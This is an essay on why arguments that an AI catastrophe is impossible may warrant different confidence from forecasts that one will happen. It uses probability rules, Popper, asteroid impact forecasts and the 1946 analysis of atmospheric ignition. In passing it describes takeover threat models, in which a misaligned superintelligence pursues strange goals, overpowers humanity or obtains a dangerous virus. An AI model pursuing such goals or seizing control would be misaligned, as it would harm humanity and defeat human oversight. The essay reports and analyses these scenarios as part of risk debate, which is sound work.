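# Conjunctive chains in catastrophe forecasts and single constraints in impossibility proofs

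## The forecast and the proof being compared

Arguments that a catastrophe will happen tend to be structured differently from arguments that it cannot, though both end in a claim about probability. A forecaster who expects a disaster usually has to explain how it would come about, and the explanation may have several steps, any of which could be wrong. Ruling out a disaster may require only a good reason to think that one thing it depends on is missing. This difference matters in the dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), where some critics of confident predictions that AI will destroy humanity say that no such prediction can warrant as much confidence as physicists had when they concluded that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

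At a meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the atmosphere enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the fusion might then sustain itself. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, estimated the probability as very low. In 1946, a year after the first nuclear test (code-named Trinity), Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin explained in a classified report that hot air radiates energy away faster than nitrogen fusion can replace it. This is an impossibility bound, an argument that an event cannot happen, or is at most extremely unlikely, because something it needs is unavailable, in this case an energy surplus.

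Accounts differ on whether physicists had ruled out ignition by the time of the test. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they already knew it was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets at Los Alamos on whether Trinity would wipe out life on Earth. But Wiescher and Langanke write that physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

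The AI case is a forecast of "AI catastrophe", which means human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence with methods remotely like today's. Artificial superintelligence is a system that would outdo every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Other writers worry about a future in which people survive but never regain control of what happens to them.

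Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than the ones its makers intended, underlies both fears. Engineers build a modern system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Nobody can yet read from those numbers what the system will aim at in a new situation.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book for the legal and security site Lawfare, reconstructs the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually, because companies are openly trying to and stand to profit from it, and because no law of physics restricts high intelligence to brains. They expect its goals to be strange, because they think training will miss its target much as evolution did when it selected humans for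 survival and reproduction and got creatures that crave ice cream and Doritos. A superintelligence with strange goals, they argue, would see little use in keeping people around, and in a conflict humanity would lose as badly as a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

### Who believes what

Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident in their forecast. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, a figure that Kraus thinks is premature. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in 2025 on Astral Codex Ten, found MIRI reluctant to give a number but guessed that it was around 95 to 99 percent. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares said on a podcast in October 2026 that it looked to him more than 50 percent likely "that we don't have a decade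 at this point". He compared his confidence to that of someone watching a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, who is sure that Carlsen will win but much less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. He also said he does not think the outcome is inevitable, which fits the "if" in the book's title, since he is campaigning for nobody to build the AI it warns about.

A larger and looser group takes the danger seriously without sharing that confidence. Alexander counts himself in this group and calls himself a boring moderate. He puts his own probability below 25 percent and describes colleagues in AI safety who would say 5, 15 or 30. He disagrees with the book partly about speed. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to him to imagine a single AI that goes from harmless to lethal too fast for anyone to notice, and after arguing with them he still does not understand why they imagine this.

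Kraus gives no number of his own. He objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what the world will do before anyone builds one. He suggests that weaker AI systems might help with alignment research while still being safe enough to use. He also points out that intelligence is not the same as power, and that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would create real obstacles for a rogue system. And he doubts that society would fail to respond to years of visible disruption. He does not side with the sceptics, who in his view cannot declare victory either.

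Several well-known people made public estimates in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on machine learning, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within ten years seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* gives a fuller account, in which he added that assuming a risk as low as 1 percent would be "very foolish". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk within the decade above 10 percent, according to the BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill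 All Humans'* (2026). This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show how far Hubinger's estimate is from Soares's.

Sceptics deny different things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers on 10 September 2026 that they need not worry about extinction by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. He denies only extinction by 2030, so a person could agree with him and still fear it in the 2040s.

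Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Eleven days later, in Seoul, he gave as his reason that AI develops gradually and across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. 박 (2026) reported these remarks in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, whose Korean headline quotes LeCun calling AI rule over humanity science fiction.

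Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts a show about AI, put the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" in a debate with Liron Shapira, and distinguished that from one in 100,000. Yet he expects AI to start improving itself within a year and gives a 5 percent chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon substitute. He rules out one AI taking control of the future because, he argues, somebody has to pay for every data centre and a market with many players will hold any single system back. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira records him comparing the doom scenario to a perpetual motion machine. That is the language of an impossibility bound, although the constraint Narayanan names is economic and the one that forbids perpetual motion is physical.

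These numbers aren't directly comparable. Some apply to the next ten years, some to 2030 or 2050, and Alexander's has no date. They also don't all describe the same event. The biggest mismatch is that some figures assume somebody builds superintelligence and others don't. Comparing those figures takes a little probability theory.

### "And", "or" and "given that"

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Suppose that 40 days out of 100 are cloudy and it rains on 10 of those 40. The probability of rain given cloud is 10/40, or 0.25. Mathematicians write this as P(rain | cloud) and read the bar as "given". The probability that a day is both cloudy and rainy is 10/100, or 0.10.

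The multiplication rule connects the two:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

With the weather figures that is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, as it should be.

The same rule shows how Soares can sound nearly certain in a book title and much less certain on a podcast without contradicting himself. The title claims that everyone dies *if* someone builds superintelligence. "More than 50 percent within a decade" has no such condition, so it also has to allow for the chance that nobody builds it in time. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a probability of 0.6 to superintelligence arriving within ten years, and 0.97 to everyone dying within those years if it does. Their probability that superintelligence arrives and everyone dies within the decade is then 0.6 × 0.97, or about 0.58.

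For more than two events, the multiplication simply continues. Each new factor is the probability of the next event given all the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A conjunctive chain is an argument whose conclusion follows only if several claims are all true. Each claim is a step, and its probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. If a person is 90 percent sure of each of five steps, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

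The rule for "or" starts with addition:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction is needed because adding the first two terms double-counts the cases where both events happen. With many events, it is quicker to calculate the probability that none happens and subtract it from 1. Suppose five safeguards each have a 0.1 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, which means that one failing makes the others neither more nor less likely to fail. The chance that all five hold is five 0.9s multiplied together, which is again 0.59. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 1 − 0.59, or 0.41. This figure depends on the failures being independent. It would be 0.1 if the five safeguards always failed together, and 0.5 if no two could fail together.

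Writers on catastrophic risk use the two rules to describe two kinds of model. In a conjunctive risk model, the disaster requires several conditions to hold at once, so it is at most as probable as the least probable condition. In a disjunctive risk model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause the disaster, so it is at least as probable as the most probable condition. These definitions come from *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Its conjunctive example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model, which treats an AI catastrophe as requiring six conditions to hold together, and its disjunctive example is Soares's. The entry acknowledges that both kinds of model simplify, since a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true or if C alone is true.

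Soares is a little awkward as an example for the critics, who say his confidence needs a long chain to hold, because he describes the same danger as having many separate ways to happen. They therefore disagree partly over which kind of model fits.

The complaint about chains is older than the book, and Alexander states a version of it that he considers reasonable. Smarter-than-human AI might take a long time to arrive, longer to spread through the economy, and longer still to overcome the advantages humans start with. If each stage has some chance of failing or dragging on, the danger might be a century away, by which time people may know how to align such systems. Alexander isn't persuaded, because he thinks it is hard to choose probabilities for the stages that put the chance of the full disaster within a decade below 5 to 10 percent. He offers this as a judgement, without working through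 the figures. If it is right, it is a reason not to dismiss the risk, but 5 to 10 percent is far below 95 and doesn't support the confidence Yudkowsky and Soares express.

According to the critics, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to show that one necessary condition was absent, meaning a condition without which the event cannot occur. Yudkowsky and Soares, the critics say, need a sufficient set, a group of conditions that together guarantee the event: somebody builds superintelligence, its goals come out wrong, it beats humanity, and nobody stops the process along the way. The asymmetry thesis is the claim that this structural difference justifies a difference in confidence, so that theory can support near certainty that a catastrophe is impossible but not near certainty that one will occur. The thesis depends on whether impossibility arguments rest on one constraint and whether forecasts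 of AI catastrophe are long chains of conditions.

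## Why excluding an event can take less than predicting it

Written out as an argument, the asymmetry thesis has four premises:

1. An event happens only if all of its necessary conditions hold.
2. Showing that one necessary condition is unattainable therefore excludes the event.
3. Predicting the event means showing that every member of some sufficient set will hold.
4. Each member of that set brings its own doubt, and the doubts accumulate.

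If the evidence about each condition is equally good, a person can be more confident in excluding an event than in predicting one.

The reasoning comes down to two inequalities. If an event E cannot happen without a condition N, then every case of E is also a case of N, and so

P(E) ≤ P(N)

If the conditions A, B and C together guarantee E, then every case in which all three hold is a case of E, and so

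P(E) ≥ P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The probability of a single necessary condition puts a ceiling on the event's probability, whereas the floor is a product of probabilities that usually shrinks as conditions are added. Suppose the evidence about any one condition leaves a 2 percent doubt. Someone with that much evidence that N, a necessary condition, is absent can be 98 percent confident that E won't happen. Someone who predicts E from five conditions, each 98 percent probable given the ones before it, has a floor of 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. To raise that floor to 98 percent, they would have to cut the doubt about each condition to about 0.4 percent.

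The product is a lower bound on the probability of E, not an estimate of it, because E might also happen in a way that doesn't involve those five conditions. A low product therefore shows only that this argument for E is weak.

### Prohibitions and prophecies

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), the philosopher Karl Popper compared laws of nature to prohibitions, because each law is equivalent to a claim that something does not exist. The law of conservation of energy, for example, can be stated as "There is no perpetual motion machine". A patent examiner who accepts that law can reject an application for such a machine without finding the fault in the drawings.

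Predicting a particular event takes more information. Popper's example is a thread that breaks. To deduce that it will break, a person needs a law and two facts about the case. The law is that threads break under loads greater than their tensile strength. The facts, which Popper called initial conditions, are that this thread can bear one pound and that somebody has hung two pounds from it.

Popper did not think this entitled anyone to extreme confidence in a law. Nobody can search the whole universe to prove that there are no perpetual motion machines, but a single working machine would refute the law that forbids them. He also denied that a theory's record of surviving tests amounts to a probability that the theory is true. The asymmetry thesis therefore needs an assumption he rejected, that a law deserves a very high probability once it has survived enough testing. This assumption is easy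 to accept for the conservation of energy but much harder to accept for a regularity in economics or politics.

In an address he reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper argued against Marxists who thought that social scientists should be able to predict revolutions as astronomers predict eclipses. He replied that scientific predictions are normally conditional, such as the prediction that water in a kettle will boil if it is heated enough. A doctor can predict unconditionally that a patient will develop a rash, but only by combining a medical regularity with a diagnosis of scarlet fever. Popper allowed long-term unconditional predictions only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system qualifies because empty space protects it from outside interference, but modern society doesn't, since it keeps changing and new scientific discoveries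 create situations unlike any before them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's title is a conditional prediction, the form Popper preferred. But a conditional prediction still has to come from a tested regularity. We can predict that a heated kettle will boil because people have boiled many kettles, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Soares's unconditional forecast for the next decade is even harder to defend by Popper's standard.

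Popper thought social scientists could also discover prohibitions. One of his examples was that a government cannot have full employment without inflation, which he described as a promising hypothesis and an open problem. So a claim that something can't be done isn't secure merely because it is negative. Prakash Narayanan's economic reason for putting the chance of AI doom at zero is a prohibition of this sort, and it has been tested far less than the conservation of energy.

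### Routes nobody has thought of

Ruling out one condition excludes an event only if every route to the event requires that condition, including routes that nobody has thought of. For example, if governments made it impossible for a rogue AI to obtain a dangerous virus from any biology laboratory, they would close one route to AI catastrophe. They would not set an upper limit on its probability, because it could still happen without the virus.

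Some conditions avoid this problem because they are part of the event's definition. An asteroid cannot hit the Earth on a given day unless both are in the same place that day. Others follow from a law that applies to every route to the event, as conservation of energy applies to every engine design. Even then, the exclusion can be wrong if the calculation behind it contains a mistake.

The premise that a forecaster must establish every member of a sufficient set is also problematic, because how much that involves depends on how finely the forecaster describes the event. In *Small Asteroid to Light Up Sky Over Africa* (2008), a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the astronomer Don Yeomans estimated that objects several feet across enter the atmosphere once every few months. If this means four a year on average, arriving at random, the probability of at least one arrival in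 the coming year is 1 − e⁻⁴, or about 98 percent, and over three years it is more than 99.999 percent. A forecaster can make this prediction without knowing which asteroids will arrive or what paths they will take. Soares claims a similar advantage for predicting AI catastrophe by comparing it to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, though Carlsen and small asteroids both have long records and AI catastrophe has none.

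A broad description makes an event easier to predict and harder to exclude. Astronomers can rule out a collision on a given day with one asteroid they have tracked. They would have to know about every asteroid to rule out all asteroid collisions that day.

### One theory, two asteroids

A precise prediction can also be a confident one. Yeomans gave his estimate in a press release about a single asteroid, 2008 TC3, which JPL expected to enter the atmosphere over northern Sudan at 5:46 the next morning, local time. An astronomer at an observatory near Tucson, Arizona, had discovered it earlier that day. Chesley, Chodas and Yeomans (2008) report in *Asteroid 2008 TC3 Strikes Earth* that JPL worked out the place and time within an hour of receiving the first data. Twenty-six observatories then supplied about 570 measurements of the asteroid's position before it passed into the Earth's shadow.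 At the expected minute, about 20 hours after the discovery, the pilots of a KLM airliner over Chad saw a flash in the part of the sky they had been told to watch, and satellites recorded it. This was the first asteroid impact anyone had predicted.

JPL's forecast depended on a conjunctive chain. The measurements had to be sound, the orbit calculation had to be right, and nothing could push the asteroid off course in the remaining hours. There was so little doubt about each step that the total doubt was still tiny.

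The astronomers were much less certain about the asteroid's size and energy than about its orbit. They had to infer its size from its brightness by assuming that its surface reflected a typical amount of light. Chesley and colleagues therefore give its energy as about one kiloton of TNT, "give or take a factor of two". Their final trajectory, which uses some measurements that arrived after the event, is accurate to within a few kilometres.

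Astronomers used the same theory to exclude an impact by 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 40 to 90 metres wide that a telescope in Chile detected in December 2024. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 reached 3.1 percent, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026). The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8 percent on 18 February 2025 and was down to 0.001 percent a week later. NASA's figure had fallen to 0.0017 percent by then, AP reported. Paul Chodas, who heads NASA's centre for studying near-Earth objects, told the news agency that there was no chance of the odds rising again.

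ESA says that an asteroid's impact probability often rises before it suddenly drops, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose observations place the asteroid somewhere on a line 400,000 kilometres long on the day of the possible impact, with every point equally likely. The Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, sits on that line, so the chance of a hit is 12,700/400,000, or about 3 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 200,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to about 6 percent. If the next observations shorten the line so that the Earth is beyond its end, the chance falls to zero.

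In this picture, JPL could predict the impact over Sudan because the whole line lay inside the Earth, and astronomers could exclude the 2032 impact because the whole line lay outside it. Predicting a hit is the same as excluding a miss, so the strength of either conclusion depends on how far the theory and the measurements together determine the outcome, not on whether it is worded as "it will" or "it won't".

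After astronomers had excluded an impact on the Earth, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a chance of about 4 percent of hitting the Moon on the same day, and it was by then too faint for them to improve the estimate. They had an excellent theory of its motion but too few measurements to predict a collision or exclude one. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 excluded a lunar impact, and the asteroid will miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres.

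The asteroids do give the asymmetry thesis some support. A line of possible positions 200,000 kilometres long can exclude a hit if all of it misses the Earth, but no line longer than the Earth is wide can make a hit certain. Excluding an impact therefore takes less accurate measurements than predicting one. However, this is because the Earth is a small target, so the advantage goes to whoever is arguing for the larger set of outcomes. Excluding a miss would be harder than excluding a hit. For AI, much then depends on whether catastrophe makes up a small or large share of the possible outcomes of building superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about.

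Popper's restriction on long-term prediction also looks slightly too strict. Asteroids orbit the Sun repeatedly, but a collision happens only once, and astronomers determined almost eight years ahead whether this one would happen. The solar system's isolation seems to matter more for prediction than its repetitiveness.

### Whether anyone has such a theory for AI

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who debated Shapira) and Sayash Kapoor think existing estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are unfit for use in government, because there is nothing like orbital mechanics to base them on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability. An insurer can point to a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. But human extinction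 caused by AI resembles nothing that has happened, and they don't think animal extinctions or the industrial revolution reveal anything about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A forecaster without past cases might still deduce a probability from a reliable model of the situation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only uncertainty is which one.

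Narayanan and Kapoor allow that asteroid impacts are an exception among extinction risks. They mean calculating how often large asteroids strike, not the path of any one asteroid. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones. With some physics and data from nuclear weapons tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this works only because the system is purely physical. The closest equivalent they find for AI is estimating how much computation a human-level system would need, but those estimates rest on much weaker assumptions about the brain and don't address loss of control.

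The asymmetry thesis requires a model that justifies an extreme probability, so "purely physical" isn't quite the right dividing line. A coin toss is purely physical, but an ordinary observer can't say which side will land up and can only be very confident in a moderate probability, 50 percent for heads.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor show varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median for experienced forecasters with good records was 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

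More recent figures don't solve the problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. This estimate can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because it assumes rapid progress and covers a different event from extinction.

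Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good record on other questions can show whose judgement to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent. The second would greatly exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk, but this would hardly affect her score. Under one standard scoring rule, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring her.

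They object that nobody has yet justified a probability for this event, though they concede that better theory could in principle justify one. They don't claim that giving a probability to a unique event is meaningless.

The best reply is that governments have to act on some view of the risk, even if nobody puts a number on it. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, makes this argument in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their own implicit model when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares two probabilities, so it needs the sort of justification that they say other people's estimates lack.

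Her evidence that forecasts can help without an obvious reference class comes from the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. Its users collectively gave 34 percent on 15 December, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, while some news outlets published articles saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, on the kind of question where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters have shown skill. Wars have happened before, and forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right.

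Hickman is more convincing when she argues that probabilities make disagreements easier to examine, and an error in her own example supports her. She imagines a person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, sees a 1 percent chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those figures imply a probability of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, that the attack happens and extinction follows. That is ten times the total risk the person started with, so at least one of the three figures has to change. If the person had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would be worrying, nobody could have found the inconsistency.

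A coherent set of numbers can still be wrong, so Hickman's reply doesn't supply the missing theory. But without that theory, the risk could be high as well as low. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, neither Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent nor Prakash Narayanan's zero can be deduced from a reliable model. To defend zero the way physicists defend the impossibility of perpetual motion, someone would need to name a condition that every route to AI catastrophe requires, and show from a well-tested theory that it can't be met. When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller studied whether the atmosphere could ignite, they looked for such a condition in an energy balance.

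## How an energy balance ruled out igniting the atmosphere

Nuclear burning can spread through air only if each region it enters gains energy faster than it loses it. Otherwise the region cools and the burning dies out. In their 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated whether fusion would heat the air faster than the air would radiate the energy away, at temperatures far higher than any existing bomb could produce.

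Nobody had measured some of the quantities they needed. For these they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers", so that a mistake would be more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

### Energy gained from fusion

Almost all the nitrogen in the air is nitrogen-14, whose nucleus contains seven protons and seven neutrons. If two of these nuclei collide hard enough, they can rearrange themselves into a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus:

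¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + α

This reaction releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with about four electronvolts from burning a carbon atom in an ordinary fire. Most other reactions between two nitrogen nuclei yield less energy, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller counted the full 17.7 MeV for every fusion. They left out one reaction that yields more, because it is rare and releases its energy as gamma rays, which would not heat the air nearby.

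They worried less about oxygen, carbon and argon, whose nuclei are more stable and would release comparatively little energy. Hydrogen needed more attention because an explosion over the ocean could throw up clouds of steam. But a hydrogen nucleus is a smaller target than a nitrogen nucleus, and they concluded hydrogen could not add much.

How often nuclei fuse depends on their cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another. The authors had no measurement for nitrogen, so they used the nuclei's geometric cross section, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres), and assumed that every collision within that area would cause fusion. This overestimates fusion, particularly at low energies, where the positive charges of the two nuclei nearly always push them apart before they can touch. The authors did the calculation once allowing for this repulsion and once ignoring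 it by keeping the cross section at 2 barns at all energies.

The energy that fusion produces, for each nitrogen nucleus in the air, is then

production = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. σ is the cross section, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the collisions in the gas. The factor of ½ appears because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

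Physicists often express very high temperatures in MeV, where 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees. If the cross section stays at 2 barns, the formula gives 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV. At 10 MeV, each nucleus produces about 1.3 MeV every microsecond.

### Energy lost as radiation

The alpha particle and the magnesium nucleus fly off at high speed and transfer energy to whatever they hit. They transfer it most easily to other nuclei, because their masses are similar, and much more slowly to electrons, which are thousands of times lighter. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made the pessimistic assumption that all the energy heats the nuclei first.

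The hot nuclei then heat the electrons. Whenever an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry their energy away.

The electrons settle at a temperature well below that of the nuclei, where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it. Cooler electrons would gain energy faster than they radiated it and warm up, and hotter ones would cool down. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" finds this temperature by setting the two rates equal, then uses it to calculate how much energy the air loses.

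This assumes that the X-rays escape, but Wiescher and Langanke point out that the Trinity fireball was opaque when heating was greatest, and so retained its heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had already considered a region large enough to trap its own radiation. Filling such a region with radiation at the temperatures needed for fusion to spread would take many orders of magnitude more energy than fusion could supply.

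### The safety factor

The authors defined a safety factor, the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production. The air cools when this factor is above 1. They found that it stays above 1 at every temperature but falls quickly as the air gets hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, a nucleus that produces 1.3 MeV in a microsecond loses about 2.1 MeV. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the authors calling this rapid fall the "only disquieting feature" of their result.

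They had reason to be uneasy, because energy production is proportional to the cross section. If the true cross section at the worst temperature had been above about 3.2 barns, instead of the 2 they assumed, the safety factor would have fallen below 1.

But a bomb would first have to heat the air that much, and heating a small pocket wouldn't be enough. Alpha particles carry much of the energy from fusion, and if they left the hot region before giving it up, the region would cool. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates that a sphere of air would need a radius of about 57 metres to retain them. Heating that sphere to 10 MeV would take all the energy from the fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material. The paper estimates that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the amount to 150 million kilograms. The Trinity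 bomb, with a yield of about 20 kilotons, fissioned roughly one kilogram.

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* also considers fusion that produces carbon and oxygen nuclei instead of alpha particles. These nuclei carry more charge and stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of 7 metres would be large enough. It would need about 540 times less energy than the larger sphere, but still far more than any bomb of the time could provide. This reaction also releases less energy to keep the burning going. The abstract gives the required volume as more than 1,000 cubic metres, and a sphere of this radius contains about 1,400. The paper suggests that hydrogen bombs might be more dangerous than fission bombs, because less of their energy would go into radiation.

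Even with a big enough bomb, the burning air would lose energy in another way. In a large region of hot air, many escaping X-rays would hit electrons. Electrons this hot would pass some of their energy to the X-rays through Compton scattering, so the radiation would carry away even more energy. This loss would grow as the burning region grew. According to the abstract, which Inside Science quotes, Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs of the required volume.

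### Any temperature, any bomb

Predicting that a bomb *would* ignite the atmosphere would have required following its energy through the casing into the air, working out how hot the air got and how fast it expanded, and showing that enough heat was left at each stage. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could skip most of this because their main comparison starts with air that is already hot. It doesn't depend on how the air got hot, so it also covers bombs that nobody had designed yet.

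The estimate of how much air a bomb could heat is an additional argument, and the energy balance would hold even if that estimate were wrong. Ignition would have required the safety factor to fall below 1, a bomb to heat enough air, and Compton scattering not to put out the burning, and all three would have been necessary.

The cross section had also not been measured, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that ignition would require a higher value than one they already had good reason to consider an overestimate. Someone predicting ignition would have had to show that the real value was high enough, which would have been harder without a measurement.

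### Bethe's comparison with the stars

Five months earlier, Bethe (1946) had published a different argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, based on the temperature a bomb actually produces. A bomb's firing mechanism, neutron reflector and other inert parts weigh many times more than its nuclear explosive. Because the explosion must heat these parts too, the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. Nuclear reactions are very slow even at the centre of an ordinary star, where the temperature is about 20 million degrees. The Sun would take several million years to use up its carbon if other reactions did not replace it.

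Many scientists had written to ask Bethe why stars can burn steadily if air can't. He replied that radiation escapes from a star very slowly, because the temperature falls gradually from the centre to the surface. A bomb heats a small volume, which quickly loses its radiation to the cold material around it. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would produce energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace that loss.

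That margin is far larger than a safety factor of 1.6, mostly because it assumes a lower temperature, and fusion depends very strongly on temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's lowest figure applies to air more than 5,000 times hotter than the centre of a star. But Bethe's margin depends on knowing what the bomb does, and he said that a detailed new check would be "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb.

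Bethe also explained why the lack of measurements didn't trouble him. The nuclei around a bomb would collide at lower energies than physicists normally used in the laboratory, and the theory for extrapolating to low energies had held up in every test on light nuclei. The main danger was an unknown resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually easily. He reported that even assuming the strongest possible resonance, calculations fell many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

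Bethe added that stars contain all the abundant elements in air and water, and that if these elements reacted easily below 20 million degrees, the stars would already have burned them. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because nobody had measured the temperature inside a star.

### What the authors did not rule out

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more cautious at the end of their report than in its abstract. They calculated the Compton losses by assuming that the burning would advance as a simple flat front, and they acknowledged that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, though they thought this unlikely. They also warned that even if the burning stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock and radioactive contamination might be catastrophic for the whole world.

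"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spreading was even less likely. But it called further work highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The physicist Percy Bridgman had raised a broader objection with Bethe in March 1946, when the US Navy was planning to test a bomb under water. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that even the best human mind had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far beyond existing experience. An energy balance partly answers him. It can leave out a reaction that nobody has thought of, but energy conservation applies to every kind of burning, so an unforeseen reaction would still need either an overlooked source of energy or some way to retain the energy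 it had.

### Later measurements

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator and measured how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other medium-heavy nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists on the project, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the measurements were wanted. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion was lower than the geometric cross section implied. The real safety factor was therefore higher than the one in LA-602.

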